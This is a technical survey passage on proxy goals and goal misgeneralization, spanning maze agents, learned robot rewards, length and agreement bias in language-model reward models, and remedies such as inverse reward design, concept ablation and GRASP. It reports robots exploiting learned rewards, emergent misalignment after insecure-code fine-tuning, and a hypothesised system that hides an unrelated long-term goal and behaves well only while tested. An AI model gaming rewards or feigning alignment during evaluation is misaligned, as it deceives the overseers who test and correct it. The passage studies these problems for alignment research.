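In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a task that closely resembles the coin levels. They started from a finding by Langosco and colleagues, whose agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then generally preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so they seemed to care about colour more than shape. In pixel data, yellow is full brightness in the red and green channels and none in the blue, so the line provides two features, red and green, that always occur together and have equal scales.

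Ramanauskas and Şimşek used small 5×5 mazes and pure colours, which cut the training time per agent from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent in the same 1,000 two-object mazes and recorded which object it touched first. An agent on its way to a line also stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so they counted touching one object first in 80 percent of mazes as a full preference.

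With textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line had learned to detect the goal through the green channel, where both objects are visible but only the line has the right shape. They attribute the difference between red and green to the textures, which are stronger in some channels than in others. When they trained 100 new agents on a black background, the results for the two colours became much more similar.

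They then gave these new agents a choice between a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as preferred green, and many had no strong preference.

When the channels have equal scales and their weights start at zero, the linear model gives each channel half the weight under gradient descent, ridge and Adam. Every agent should then go to the nearer line and touch each colour first in about half of the mazes. This prediction matches the average over all the agents and the behaviour of agents without a strong preference, but not the behaviour of those that clearly favoured one colour.

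Random starting weights can explain the rest, because in a small maze a tiny difference in weight is enough to make an agent always choose the same color. If γ is 0.99 and neither line is ever more than eight steps nearer than the other, an agent with 52 percent of its weight on green always goes to the green line. In the earlier example of random starting weights, the shares had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. With that spread, about 39 percent of runs would always choose red, 39 percent would always choose green, and in the other 22 percent distance would sometimes decide. Agents can therefore split evenly between red and green even if each one gives the two colors nearly equal weight.

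Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent chooses a channel arbitrarily, but the red and green test can't distinguish such a choice from a slight preference for one channel.

The researchers checked whether agents that preferred the green line to the red line also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as agents relying on the green channel would. The relationship accounted for 56 percent of the variation between agents, less than the researchers expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Positive weights on the two channels can't produce this order, because the gem is bright in both channels and would score higher than a line that is bright in only one. That agent must also have responded to shape.

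To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had single-channel colours. If a behaviour occurs in one run in 512, an engineer who trains ten agents has a 98 percent chance of never seeing it.

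### Colour, shape and training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, so that colour and shape always occurred together. Most agents then had a second stage of training with another object. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

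One test of whether an agent's choices were consistent gave each object a score and predicted choices from the scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, as expected if each agent had fixed values. However, each result is an average over 100 mazes, so the test can't detect whether an agent's choice depended on the layout. The test also scores whole objects, so it doesn't show that an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape.

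Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest. In the linear model's terms, shape had the larger effective scale for these networks.

The order of the training stages could also change the final preferences considerably. Features of the first object kept their value after the second stage, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the second object's new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. This is the blocking effect of the Rescorla–Wagner model.

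Brown and Young built a predictive model of training, partly inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner model, that describes an agent by a few numbers. They show that the model's updates amount to repeated projections onto hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of a line. Gradient descent on two weights also makes a projection when it moves from the starting weights to the closest point on the line a·w_g + b·w_p = c. Brown and Young's findings are good evidence that inherited weight matters in agents that learn from pixels, as well as in fitted rewards.

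### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a single agent closely, whereas the previous two studies compare many. The agent is one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

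Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" is right that often. A logistic regression was right 82.4 percent of the time using three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of the three was larger.

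Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Distances predict the agent's choice, but that is not enough to show this, because an agent with fixed weights also switches targets at a certain difference in distance. A more useful test is whether the choice depends on the right distances.

Let w_g be the weight on the cheese and w_p the weight on the corner, and let d_g and d_p be the steps to each from the decision square. Reaching the cheese ends the level but reaching the corner does not. If the corner paid only once, the agent could go there and then come back for the cheese, so a weighted sum explains the missed cheese better if the corner pays at every step. The agent then chooses the cheese if

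w_g·γ^d_g > w_p·γ^d_p / (1 - γ).

In logarithmic form, the prediction depends on distance only through d_g - d_p. The table compares this prediction with the results for 13 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15.

| Change in the maze | Effect on cheese-seeking under fixed weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More steps to the cheese | Less | Less in all 13 networks |
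| More steps to the corner | More | No use as a single predictor in the main network |
| Longer straight line to the cheese, same number of steps | None | Less in 9 networks, none in 3, more in 1 |
| Longer straight line from cheese to corner, same distances to the cheese | None, if steps to the corner also stay the same | Less in all 13 networks |

Only the first row clearly fits. The second row is weak evidence against fixed weights, because a distance that predicts nothing by itself might still matter once the number of steps to the cheese is held constant. Mini and colleagues note that the best policy would generally depend only on steps, because of discounting. They are confident that the number of steps matters but more cautious about straight-line distance. Leaving out either measure lowers the accuracy by less than a percentage point.

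The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, and accuracy falls to 75.9 percent without it. A weighted sum could account for this if the proxy were closeness to the top right instead of the corner itself, since an agent going to cheese near the corner would then lose little proxy reward. The results therefore count against a weighted sum of a reward for cheese and a reward for being in the corner, but they don't rule out all fixed weights or establish that the agent switches between goals.

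The analysis also had to divide weight between correlated variables, the problem it was meant to study. Mini and colleagues first used six distances, including the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the corner region. These two were so highly correlated that the regression gave one a coefficient of -2.522 and the other 0.282, although a larger value of either one alone predicted less cheese-seeking. They kept the three distances whose coefficients had the same sign in all 2,000 random splits of the data, and warned against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients.

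They also found that eleven of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the values came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often drew the agent to a chosen part of the maze.

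In another experiment, Mini and colleagues calculated how the layer's values changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A larger weight on the cheese should have made the agent seek it more. They think the subtraction mostly keeps the network from detecting the cheese, in which case the result shows little about how much the agent values it. These experiments show that the network represents the intended goal even though the agent often ignores it, but they don't show how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

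### Rewards learned from preferences

When a reward is learned from preferences, researchers can examine the learned reward as well as the agent's behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. A program generated the preferences from a known true reward. The networks' inputs contained everything needed to recover that reward, along with features that had no effect on it. The researchers then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one.

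| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failed robots, which were trained on the learned reward, scored higher on it than the successful robots did. They therefore failed for some reason other than being poor at maximizing that reward.

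In the feeding task's training data, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position fell together. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The robot therefore received more reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In both tasks, the robot pushed the proxy far beyond its training values, as in the earlier example with ten doors.

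When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the reaching task, the robot performed much better, and the more of these features they left in, the worse it did. Removing them also slightly improved the prediction of held-out preferences, so the proxy was not perfectly correlated with the intended goal and the data contained some evidence against it. That evidence had little effect on the fitted reward.

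Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed six small grid tasks with a built-in proxy. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. Calm water coincides with success in recorded runs that stop at the goal, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, 90 percent of the training levels tie the goal to a position or a colour, and the test levels do not.

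Chen and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. On a task with lava, standard preference learning earned an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83. They explain that good methods differ from bad ones in how often a seed produces a reward for the wrong goal. The average return combines these different runs, so it is a poor guide to what any single reward model has learned.

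The paper's own method requests the comparisons predicted to be most informative and sorts the recorded runs into a full ranking. It scored 17.65 on the lava task, with a standard deviation of only 1.97. On a task where the agent must go to a particular door, all the methods did poorly, even though a tenth of the training levels lacked the built-in bias.

### Length and quality in language models

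Many features are correlated in the data used to train reward models for language models. Better answers are often longer, for example, so people's choices may favour length even if they care only about quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight. The preferred answers may have more of it on average, or it may be correlated with a relevant feature. Adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature reduces this weight, because the pairs act as separating examples. Adding more comparisons of the original kind doesn't remove it.

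The correlation between reward and length is a poor measure of the reward's weight on length. Suppose quality and length are standardized and have a correlation of 0.5, and the reward is quality minus 0.2 times length. The reward then has a correlation of 0.33 with length, although its weight on length is negative. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) makes the same objection to simple correlations and instead compares pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon.

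Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *One Bias After Another* to measure length bias in five reward models. For each school maths problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct one and with a long correct one. The short answers averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct answer higher equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five models ranked it higher more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, ranked it higher more often when it was short, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

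One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still had a correlation of 0.267 between reward and length on a broader set of responses. As in the calculation above, a model can penalize length when correctness is fixed and still give longer answers higher rewards overall. But the two measurements come from different data, so the bias itself may also differ between maths problems and other topics.

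Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models by deleting one direction from a model's internal activations. This worked well for length, reducing the oldest model's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. It did not work for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models scored the wrong answer higher in 24 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the model. Deleting a direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The signal for agreement overlaps with signals that the reward depends on.

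In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define reliance on a feature as its coefficient in the best linear approximation to the reward. They assume that no feature is redundant, so this measure can't be used to determine how a reward model divides weight between two features that always occur together. Even when features are distinct, the coefficients depend on which responses the researcher uses, and training a language model on the reward changes the model's responses.

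Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the practical risk by training a small language model with a penalty on length. Average responses fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. They found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough to rule out a similar shift from one proxy to another.

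### Which mixture to expect in advanced systems

These experiments involve small agents and existing reward models. For more capable systems, we have only forecasts and arguments. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers what goals might emerge in Agent-3, a future system imagined by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that can do the work of a human research engineer. It distinguishes weighted compromises, in which a system always balances its goals against one another, from if-else compromises, in which the system pursues one goal under some condition and another otherwise.

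His example of an if-else compromise is a company that pursues profit but would turn to disaster relief if a disaster struck right outside its doors. A company balancing the two goals would also give some of its profits to relief elsewhere or prepare for disasters in advance. The if-else company passes up easy ways to serve its other goal, just as the agent walks past a coin one step off its route.

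Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely if-else compromises and weighted compromises were to feature prominently in an accurate account of Agent-3's goals. Kokotajlo gave if-else compromises 80 percent and weighted compromises 40 percent. One colleague gave each 90 percent, and the other gave each 80 percent. A person's two estimates can add up to more than 100 percent because a system can have both kinds of compromise.

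Kokotajlo uses the cheese maze as an example of a learned proxy. In his reading, the agent goes to the top right corner unless it is already there, in which case it goes to the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the mazes where the cheese was outside the corner region, which doesn't support such a simple rule. A rule that also depends on how close the cheese is would fit better, but it would be harder to distinguish from a weighted sum.

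He also suggests that a system's goals may be stable only in situations like those in training. In very different situations, how it extends them may depend on chance and the details of its history. The results would then vary between runs, as with the agents that preferred red or green lines.

Some alignment researchers ask what training selects for. Reinforcement learning strengthens the tendencies that lead to rewarded actions, so a system should end up with motives that earn high reward in training. Very different motives can do this. A system might want reward itself, or it might have some unrelated long-term goal and perform well so that its developers will deploy it. It might also have several narrower drives, each active in certain situations.

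A drive that is active only in some situations has to correlate with reward only in those situations. Many conditional mixtures of drives are therefore possible, especially if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Training on a wide variety of tasks makes such mixtures less likely. If a system has no suitable drive for a new kind of task, a broader motive such as wanting reward can still lead it to the rewarded action, and training then strengthens that motive.

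Training selects equally for motives that lead to the same actions throughout, just as every point on the line fits the coin levels equally well. Which motive a system ends up with then depends on other influences, such as habits from earlier training on text or a bias in the training process towards simpler motives. Developers select again when they test a system in new situations and reject it if it behaves badly. Such tests can reveal a proxy if it leads to different actions from the goal, but they also favour any system that recognizes the test and behaves well only while it lasts.

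## Keeping the uncertainty or removing the proxy

When a line of weights fits the training data, a reward model stores only one point on it. An engineer can keep track of the other points and have the agent act cautiously or ask questions. Alternatively, the engineer can use knowledge about the proxy to reduce its weight. As before, uncited results come from short calculations for the coin and the exit.

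### What the data leave uncertain

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, and uses the data to turn it into a posterior. Suppose the prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation t, and the recorded rewards contain normal noise of variance σ². The most probable weights are then the ones that minimize

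Z·(c - s)² + (σ²/t²)·(w_g² + w_p²).

This is ridge regression with λ = σ²/t². The posterior is also normal, so its peak, which is the ridge solution, equals its mean.

The posterior also has a width, which ridge software usually doesn't report. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. For the coin and the exit, the posterior variance is

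1 / (Z·(a² + b²)/σ² + 1/t²) along (a, b), and t² along (b, -a).

More records shrink the variance along (a, b) towards zero, but the variance along the undetermined direction stays at its prior value, t², however many levels the engineer adds.

With a = b = 1, the coin's weight is half the sum of two quantities, w_g + w_p and w_g - w_p. The data fix w_g + w_p at c. The difference w_g - w_p had a variance of 2·t² before training and still has it afterwards. The variance of w_g is therefore 2·t²/4, and the standard deviation of the reward for a coin alone is

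t/√2.

The same holds for an exit alone. This uncertainty was t before training. If c = t = 1, unlimited data of this kind remove only 29 percent of it. A coin alone then has an expected value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and there is a 24 percent chance that its true value is negative.

For other scales, the standard deviation is t·a·b/√(a² + b²). With a = 1 and b = 3, the posterior mean gives the exit 90 percent of the reward, but if c = t = 1, the probability that the exit contributes more than the coin is only about two in three.

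Some reward models for language models do report this width. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such methods, including a linear last layer with a normal prior, which gives an uncertainty for every response. If the responses in every compared pair differ only along (1, 1), the uncertainty for a response with only one of the two features never falls below t/√2.

### Whether an even split is a mistake

Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to only the coin mattering and only the exit mattering, and the feature that matters has a true weight of 1. If the learner uses the weights (0.5, 0.5), its squared error on a coin without an exit is 0.25 in both cases. If it uses (1, 0), the error is 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. The even split is therefore a sound hedge for a learner with no reason to favour either feature.

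The mean reward is also enough for choosing actions, as long as the agent maximizes expected reward and can't learn anything more. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that planning with a distribution over rewards is then the same as planning with its mean.

An agent that can ask which object matters needs more than the mean weights. Suppose again that each trip reduces the reward by 0.6. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the agent stays put and gets zero reward. If it could first find out which object matters, it would fetch that one and get 0.4, so the answer is worth up to 0.4. But a learner that is sure of an even split stores the same two weights as one that has no idea which object matters, so the agent can't tell from the weights whether asking is worthwhile.

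The hedge also doesn't take into account what the designer knows. A designer who is 95 percent sure that the coin is the goal should want weights of about (0.95, 0.05), but ordinary ridge has no way to include that belief. If the scales are unequal, with b three times a, the equal-variance prior implies that the exit's contribution is typically three times as large as the coin's. Nobody may believe this, since it follows only from the units.

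### Ensembles

Engineers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of models trained separately on the same task. They treat the predictions for an input as unreliable if the models disagree about it.

This fails in the coin levels if every member starts from zero. Gradient descent takes each member to the same minimum-norm weights, so they all predict the same reward for a coin alone, even if each trains on a different sample of the levels. Osband and colleagues argue more generally that resampling the data cannot capture uncertainty that comes from outside the data.

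Varying the starting weights across an ensemble can reveal the ambiguity. Suppose each member's weights start at independent normal values with standard deviation t, and each member trains without weight decay. With a = b = 1, training brings w_g + w_p to c and leaves w_g - w_p at its starting value, so the members' rewards for a coin alone have a standard deviation of t/√2, the same as under the Bayesian posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general result that, for linear models, drawing starting weights from the prior and then optimizing produces a sample from the posterior.

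Decay towards zero destroys this information. At the typical settings used earlier, it halves the spread between ensemble members in about 23,000 steps. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the members may overfit without regularization but become too similar with it. The remedy is to pull each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

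*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) shows that this procedure generally underestimates the variance of each parameter. One exception is a set of perfectly correlated parameters, for which it recovers the posterior exactly. Decay towards the starting weights lets a single model keep inherited weight on the exit, but in an ensemble it usefully keeps the members different.

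The engineer still chooses the size of the spread. With the random starting weights of the earlier example, the ensemble members' predicted rewards for a coin alone average 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. If the coin's true value is 1, the average is off by about seven standard deviations. The spread gives a useful warning only if the starting weights vary about as much as the true weights plausibly could.

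In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were similarly accurate on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

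Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members had only different fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single models. Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that all members shared. For example, summaries became too short when Eisenstein and colleagues optimized for factual accuracy and too wordy when they optimized for quality.

Averaging more reward models doesn't correct an error they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model trained on an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable true reward as n grows, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. But in the coin levels, the average weights of many randomly started reward models approach (0.5, 0.5), which is unbiased only if those are the true weights.

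Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all share. Any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero can be added to the true quality and subtracted from every judge's error without changing the scores or the disagreement. An engineer therefore needs an outside measure of quality or a further assumption to detect a shared error.

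### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same Bayesian idea to rewards that a designer writes by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. A designer presumably tested the reward in some training environment, so the evidence shows only that the reward leads to good behaviour there.

In their model, the probability that a designer with true weights w writes down a particular reward is proportional to

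exp(β·w·φ),

where φ is the vector of average feature totals that an agent with the written reward collects in training, and β measures how good the designer is at this. Inverse reward design uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a posterior over w. The hard part is the normalizing constant, which requires solving a planning problem for every reward that the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with a finite sample of rewards, or by pretending that the designer gave β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour.

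In the coin levels, every possible written reward leads to feature totals that are multiples of (a, b), so the evidence depends only on a·w_g + b·w_p. The posterior therefore keeps the prior's full spread along the undetermined direction, even if the designer deliberately wrote (1, 0), a reward for coins alone. The method protects against the designer writing down the proxy by mistake, but it also discards the information in a correct choice.

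The agent then draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward, meaning the lowest reward under any of those vectors. With the samples (1, 0) and (0, 1), the worst-case reward is 0 for a coin alone or an exit alone and 1 for a place with both. The agent therefore goes where the coin and exit still occur together.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where a robot was meant to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also included 5 percent lava. In one experiment, two sensors each reported the type of terrain. Their readings were perfectly correlated in training, like the coin and the exit. In the test maps, one sensor reported lava as the target and the other reported it as grass.

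A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive onto the lava if the lava was closer than the real target. The robot with inverse reward design did so less often, and headed for the target on which both sensors agreed. It also avoided lava when the designer had left lava out of the reward.

A harder version had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, and the robot again mostly avoided the lava. Both robots did much worse when the reward was based on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes classified lava as the target.

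The drawback is that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. In the coin example with c = t = 1, an agent that draws ten samples has a 94 percent chance of including at least one with a negative weight on the coin. With such a sample, it leaves a lone coin where it is, even though the designer wants only coins.

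The agent's behavior also depends on how it computes the worst case. Suppose it can collect the coin and then reach the exit. If it takes the minimum over whole routes, the total reward for doing both is 1 under every sampled weight vector, so it does both. If it takes the minimum separately at each step, it can assume a negative weight on the coin at one step and on the exit at the next, and do neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version substantially more robust in their tests, probably because a small sample rarely contains one weight vector that is the worst case for every terrain.

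### Queries that separate the features

A program can ask the designer questions to remove the uncertainty instead of working around it. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the program repeatedly offers the designer a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. The program chooses each set for its expected information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the designer's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The subtraction keeps the program from choosing questions whose answers are unpredictable only because people answer inconsistently.

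In their example, Alice uses a flight-booking assistant and forgets to penalize overnight flights, because the best flight in training happens to be a daytime one. The program then asks her to choose between two rewards that ignore stopovers. The assistant would book a $6 overnight flight under one and an $8 daytime flight under the other. Neither is Alice's favourite, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

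Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers and 20 features, and measured the loss of reward in unseen environments. Randomly chosen small sets did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five queries, and actively chosen sets did better still.

A query can only distinguish between features that differ somewhere in the environment. In the coin levels, any two candidate rewards whose weights have a positive sum send the agent to the same spot, so the designer sees no difference in behavior to choose between. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for features that are absent from training, and suggest designing new environments. Minimax-regret training also depends on a simulator that can produce levels where the features differ.

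Once such a level exists, the program needs few questions. Suppose it assigns equal probability to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and asks the person whether a coin alone or an exit alone is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person answers correctly 73 percent of the time, and each answer of "coin" multiplies the odds in favour of the coin by about 2.7. The program reaches 95 percent confidence when one option leads by three answers, which takes about six questions on average.

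*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines queries to the designer with cautious planning. The program collects the environments that an agent meets in use, queries the designer about them in batches and carries the updated probabilities over to the next batch. The agent chooses plans with low uncertainty until the answers determine the reward. In grid-world tests, the method adapted quickly to new features. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy in advance, but must be available to answer and able to recognize the intended outcome.

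### A heavier penalty on the proxy

A designer who already knows which feature is the proxy can build that knowledge into the fit. Let the penalty be λ_g·w_g² + λ_p·w_p². As with the p-norms, the penalty must grow with each weight in proportion to that feature's scale, so for some number μ

2·λ_g·w_g = μ·a and 2·λ_p·w_p = μ·b.

The contributions a·w_g and b·w_p are therefore in the ratio a²/λ_g to b²/λ_p. If R is the penalty ratio λ_p/λ_g, the coin's share is

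R·a² / (R·a² + b²).

| Penalty ratio R | Coin's share, b = a | Coin's share, b = 3a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 99 | 99% | 92% |
| 891 | 99.9% | 99% |

A much smaller R is enough with the lasso, which puts all the weight on the feature with the lower penalty per unit of reward. That feature is the coin once R exceeds b/a, so if b = 3a, the coin gets all the weight whenever R is above 3.

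In the Bayesian reading, each weight's penalty is the noise variance divided by that weight's prior variance, as Pearce and colleagues also set it. A penalty ratio of 99 therefore means assuming that the exit's weight is probably about ten times closer to zero than the coin's. With a = b = c = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1 for the coin, raising the ratio from 1 to 99 changes the posterior for a coin alone from 0.5 ± 0.71 to 0.99 ± 0.1. If the designer confuses the proxy with the goal and penalizes the coin instead, the coin's value becomes 0.01 ± 0.1, which is wrong and has almost no uncertainty to warn anyone of the error.

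### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A neural network has no single weight on the exit to penalize, but it may represent the exit as a direction in its internal activations. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes such directions while fine-tuning a language model. Someone first has to find and label the directions that correspond to the unwanted concept. CAFT then subtracts each activation's component along those directions, so later layers can't use the concept to reduce the training error.

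In the linear model, this works perfectly if the coin and exit directions are perpendicular. The exit no longer contributes to the reward during training, so the coin must account for all of it.

If the coin and exit directions overlap, removing the exit direction also removes part of the coin direction. Let both directions have length 1 and let κ be the cosine of the angle between them. The remaining part of the coin direction has length √(1 - κ²). An exact fit still gives a coin alone the full reward and an exit alone no reward, but its weight vector has to be longer by a factor of 1/√(1 - κ²), which is 2.3 at κ = 0.9 and 7.1 at κ = 0.99.

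A penalty then shrinks the learned reward. With λ = 0.1·Z, the model predicts 91 percent of c at κ = 0, 66 percent at κ = 0.9 and 17 percent at κ = 0.99. At κ = 1, the two features point in the same direction, so the model can learn nothing about the coin.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of concept matters. In a model trained to predict deaths from patient records, blocking concepts related to artifacts of the records improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of concepts related to mortality made them worse.

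### Finding the direction without labels

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose GRASP, a method that doesn't need labels. They study cases such as emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The training examples came from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. Every example therefore combined the task with a malicious persona, just as every coin level combines the coin with the exit.

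GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each weight matrix, it then finds the strongest direction of the resulting change, a pair of singular vectors u and v. Finally, it discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again from the original model, replacing each gradient matrix G with

G - (uᵀ·G·v)·u·vᵀ.

This prevents the new training from changing the weights along the direction it found.

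The method assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a complex task spreads its changes over many directions. The persona must also produce larger gradients, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect because the original model would find it surprising in this context. Under these assumptions, they prove that the direction found matches the persona's direction with an error of at most

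2·M/(A·√r),

plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Here M is the size of the average task gradient, A is the average size of the persona's gradient and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If A is five times M and r is 25, the bound is 0.08.

They tested GRASP on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Writing vulnerable code counted as success, because they were testing whether the model could learn that narrow skill without the persona. The misalignment rate in the table excludes incoherent answers.

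| Method | Labels needed | Misaligned answers on general questions | Vulnerable code on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, better-performing version | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass | Yes | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | Yes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

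With the labelled direction, misalignment returned in the second pass over the data because the model learned other directions for the persona. Copies of a proxy cause the same problem in the linear model. If six copies of the exit feature have the same scale as the coin, deleting one copy lowers the exit's total share of the weight only from 86 to 83 percent.

In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 percent and left the score for following the training style at 2.28 out of 5. Removing the direction from activations when the model was in use reduced misaligned answers to 0.3 percent, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions. In this case, the direction evidently encoded part of the task.

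The third test used financial advice documents from Reddit, 70 percent of which leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 34 to 47 percent, while with GRASP the rate rose only to 40 percent. The model trained with GRASP gave more substantive financial answers than the ordinarily fine-tuned model, but less substantive ones than the original model.

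Projecting gradients and removing activations differ in how they treat weight that is already on the proxy. Suppose a = b = c = 1, the coin's weight starts at 0 and the exit's at 0.6, and the engineer has identified the exit correctly. Gradient projection keeps the exit's weight at 0.6 and trains the coin's weight up to 0.4. Removing the exit from the activations during training brings the coin's weight to 1, but the exit's weight also stays at 0.6 because it receives no gradient. If the exit is present in the activations again when the model is used, the predicted reward for coin and exit together is 1.6. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues want to preserve what the original model learned, which is sensible for a useful concept but leaves an inherited proxy in place.

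GRASP replaces labels with the assumption that the strongest direction of change is the proxy. If the intended feature produces the strongest change, GRASP removes that feature instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction and using subject knowledge to judge whether to remove it, so a person may still have to recognize the proxy.

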